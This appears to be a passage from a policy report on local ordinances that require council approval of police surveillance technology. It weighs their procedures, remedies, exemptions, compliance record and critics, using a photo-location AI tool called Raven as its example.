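Stanley worried that an image-analysis tool just reliable enough for people to stop checking it could lead to false accusations, and that a better one would reveal more about people from the same pictures. The chief executive of Ambient.ai, a security analytics company, said the new models solve "all the problems" that had held back older video analytics. But when the research firm IPVM tested another company's product, it found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". These comments are from March 2025 or earlier, and AI models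 have improved a lot since then, so the danger from tools that work well has probably grown. Without accuracy figures for Raven, it is impossible to say whether its errors or what it reveals about people is the greater danger.

None of these statements includes a proposal for a special rule on interior photographs. The outcome of a dispute over such a photograph would depend on how police got it and how far a court was willing to extend *Kyllo*.

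### Ordinances that require council approval

Many advocates want elected officials to decide which surveillance tools police may have. In 2016 the ACLU and its partners began a campaign for local laws on Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). According to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*, the 17 national partners included the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, which rarely campaign together. Miami Beach, in Miami-Dade County, was among the first cities where officials announced a proposal. But *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists neither Los Angeles nor any place in Florida among the adopters.

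The laws vary, but a guide by EFF describes the usual procedure:

1. The police department publishes an impact report and a proposed policy for using the tool.
2. The public receives notice and a chance to comment. Davis, California, allows at least 30 days before the council's hearing.
3. In some cities, an advisory body with knowledge of surveillance technology makes a recommendation.
4. The council approves the tool and its policy, demands changes or refuses.
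5. If the council approves, the department reports each year on how it used the tool and whether it followed the policy.

The LAPD's Special Order No. 11 has similar steps, but it is a police order, and appointed commissioners vote. EFF also wants a stricter test for approval and praises Oakland's law, which requires the council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no less harmful alternative would achieve the same goal. A council applying that test to Raven might ask how often detectives could have found the house by interviewing witnesses.

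San Francisco's ordinance would probably cover Raven more clearly than the LAPD order does. In *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), the California Court of Appeal quotes the ordinance's definition, which includes software designed to process "visual" or "location" information that someone could associate with a person or group. A tool that turns a picture of a room into an address seems to fit that definition, whether or not it "accesses" a non-public place.

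More cities adopted surveillance rules in 2026. Urbana, Illinois, now requires its council to approve new police technology and databases (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). Councilors in Quincy, Massachusetts, gained greater oversight after residents raised privacy concerns (Boston 25 News, 2026, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*). An ordinance in Anchorage, Alaska, expressly covers AI programs (Hughes, 2026, *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*).

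### Enforcement

Ordinances can give residents and defendants remedies that Special Order No. 11 does not. The examples in the table come from EFF and NACDL, and the last column applies them to a photo-location tool that police used without approval.

| Remedy | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may sue | Boston | A resident could sue without proving that police had looked for their home |
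| Damages | Oakland | A person whom police unlawfully subjected to the tool could claim money |
| Exclusion of evidence | Somerville, Massachusetts | A defendant could challenge the evidence even if using the tool was not a Fourth Amendment search |
| Workplace discipline | Lawrence, Massachusetts | A detective who used an unapproved website could face discipline |

The first remedy suits a tool like Raven because people rarely learn that police have analyzed a photograph of their home. San Francisco allows only people affected by a violation to sue, and only after the city has had 30 days to fix the problem. EFF opposes such grace periods because a department can ignore the law until someone threatens to sue.

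A rule excluding evidence might be hard to copy in Los Angeles. California's legislature needed a two-thirds vote to exclude evidence through CalECPA, so a city council may not be able to do it by ordinance.

### Police objections to prior approval

The main objection to these ordinances is that they delay police. In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the city's rules by approving Proposition E. Supporters argued that it would free police from oversight that can cause delays, according to KQED's *Proposition E*. A member of the mayor's staff had told the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, that police would get a one-year pilot period "to experiment" with new technology, according to Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*. The ACLU of Northern California called the measure "dangerous and misleading", and EFF warned that it would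 turn the city into a laboratory.

Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, police may now use a new tool for up to a year before they send the Board of Supervisors a policy for it. They may then keep using it unless the board votes to disapprove the policy. If Los Angeles had a similar rule, detectives there could run photographs through Raven for a year before any public vote.

A pilot lets officials judge a tool by its results instead of voting on a vendor's promises. Proposition E had allowed San Francisco police to try a device that tracks cars during pursuits before the city's supervisors approved a policy for it. Supervisor Alan Wong said such tools needed "clear restrictions, accountability and public oversight" and believed the policy had them, Local News Matters reported. A pilot of Raven could produce the error rate that is missing now, but only if officers recorded every wrong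 address, and the people living at those addresses would bear the risk during the trial.

Some agencies also argue for secrecy. San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney can exempt a tool by certifying that complying with the ordinance would obstruct their work. In their letters, they argued that the required disclosures might help criminals avoid detection (San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, 2025). The sheriff had exempted 22 technologies and the district attorney 26.

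The argument for secrecy has some force for a photo-location tool, since a suspect who knew about it might crop the background out of a picture. But the public already knows that Raven exists, and a policy could state who may use it and when without explaining how it identifies where a photo was taken. The San Francisco auditors suggested keeping sensitive details confidential while still requiring a use plan and monitoring reports, which seems better than a complete exemption.

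They also recommended matching oversight to risk. San Francisco's ordinance applies the same process to a device that anonymously counts people entering a park as to a drone capable of face recognition. San Jose instead considers whether a use is punitive, whether it collects identifying information such as an address, and whether people receive notice or consent. A police tool for locating homes would raise concerns on all three counts, so San Jose would probably treat it as high-risk and require community outreach and city council review. A risk-based process would partly answer the complaint about delay, because low-risk tools could be approved quickly.

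The exemption for San Francisco's sheriff suggests that an ordinance would achieve less in Miami-Dade, where the force is a sheriff's office and state law protects its purchasing. New York City's ordinance is a more modest model. It only requires disclosure because the city council cannot refuse police technology, according to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. It is unclear whether Florida law would let a county require even disclosure from a sheriff.

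### San Francisco's private cameras

Restore the Fourth, which campaigns for these ordinances, also cites San Francisco as a warning. It claims that police there partnered with private businesses to "evade" the 2019 ordinance, though the courts' account is less clear-cut.

In June 2019, shortly before the ordinance took effect, a business association in Union Square gave police access to its cameras for the Pride celebration. Police got access again in May and June 2020, during protests over George Floyd's murder, without the supervisors' approval. The trial court found that an officer had checked a laptop several times for crowds forming in the square and had seen "no activity". EFF said police monitored more than 300 cameras for eight days in the same episode, while ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)* (2020) puts the number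 of cameras on the link at more than 400. The accounts differ partly over whether having access to a camera counts as monitoring it.

Three activists sued, and the city relied on a clause that let departments keep using technology they had used before the ordinance took effect. EFF and the ACLU, which represented the activists, replied that police had previously viewed only a few of the cameras, for 24 hours. EPIC's director supported the suit in *Preserving Community Control of Police Surveillance is Essential to Protect Privacy* (Butler, 2022) and called the business associations' own rules for their cameras "necessary, but not sufficient".

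The trial judge ruled for the city in February 2022. The appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding who was right, because the supervisors had since approved a policy for private cameras. No court found that police had broken the ordinance, and the claim that they had "evaded" it comes from advocates. Under the trial judge's interpretation, brief use in 2019 was enough for police to delay a vote for more than three years. A similar clause would matter if a detective had tried Raven once before the rule took effect.

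A private partner could also run the search and give police only the result. San Francisco requires approval for agreements under which an outsider "regularly provides" surveillance data, but it mostly lets departments receive other information from outsiders. If a detective occasionally asked a friend at another agency to run a photograph through Raven, the department might not need approval to receive the resulting address.

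### Compliance with the ordinances

Some police departments have ignored these laws. Boston police repeatedly used social media monitoring tools without the council approval that a 2021 ordinance requires, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). The department disclosed this in its required annual surveillance report. Councilors have proposed amendments, including one that would require police to stop using a tool if the council disapproves it. Fatema Ahmad, who heads the Muslim Justice League, called it "really embarrassing" that the law needed to spell this out.

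San Francisco's problem was partly a lack of staff. In October 2025 its auditors found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The city had assigned one full-time employee to administer the ordinance.

### Whether such rules legitimize surveillance

Other activists think these ordinances would do harm even if police obeyed them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016) argued that Santa Clara County's pioneering ordinance "legitimizes and fuels" surveillance and that such systems are harder to abolish once they become routine. The coalition, which also opposed the LAPD's 2022 rule, demanded a total ban on new surveillance technology and an immediate end to existing programs.

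Khan and White wrote in *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished* that the LAPD adopted a face-recognition system even though more than 98% of the people who responded to a request for public comment rejected it. People who comment on such proposals are not a representative sample of residents, but the episode shows that public comment doesn't always change the outcome. Khan and White also argued that majority support wouldn't make surveillance acceptable, since most white Americans once approved of segregation.

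In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition quotes Brian Hofer, who runs a nonprofit that promotes these ordinances, privately telling the LAPD that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the model. That is awkward for supporters, who present the council's power to reject proposals as a main benefit.

Restore the Fourth replies that ordinances can keep police from adopting a tool without a formal rejection, because police may prefer to avoid the approval process. In Somerville, police withdrew requests for license-plate readers and video-analysis software after councilors pushed back. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership with Amazon Ring, the doorbell-camera company. Both claims could be true, since withdrawn proposals don't count as rejections.

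PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reports that San Diego's council, which has an approval ordinance, voted 7–0 on November 16, 2026, to drop Flock. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, noted that several members had changed their positions amid concerns about privacy and police abuse. Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, wrote that the mayor could veto the decision. It is unclear whether he did, or how much the ordinance contributed to the vote.

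Southerland takes a position between the two camps in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. He accepts that an approval process can make surveillance look legitimate, and he found "scant evidence" that oversight laws have been central to stopping police technologies, apart from outright bans. But he thinks activists can use the information these laws produce to organize against a tool. That seems right for Raven, because opponents currently have no contract or policy to object to.

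A total ban would avoid the problem of legitimacy, but it would also stop officers from using a photo-location tool to find a child shown being abused in a picture. The coalition's 2016 appeal doesn't discuss such cases, which would probably be the hardest for the coalition to answer before a city council.
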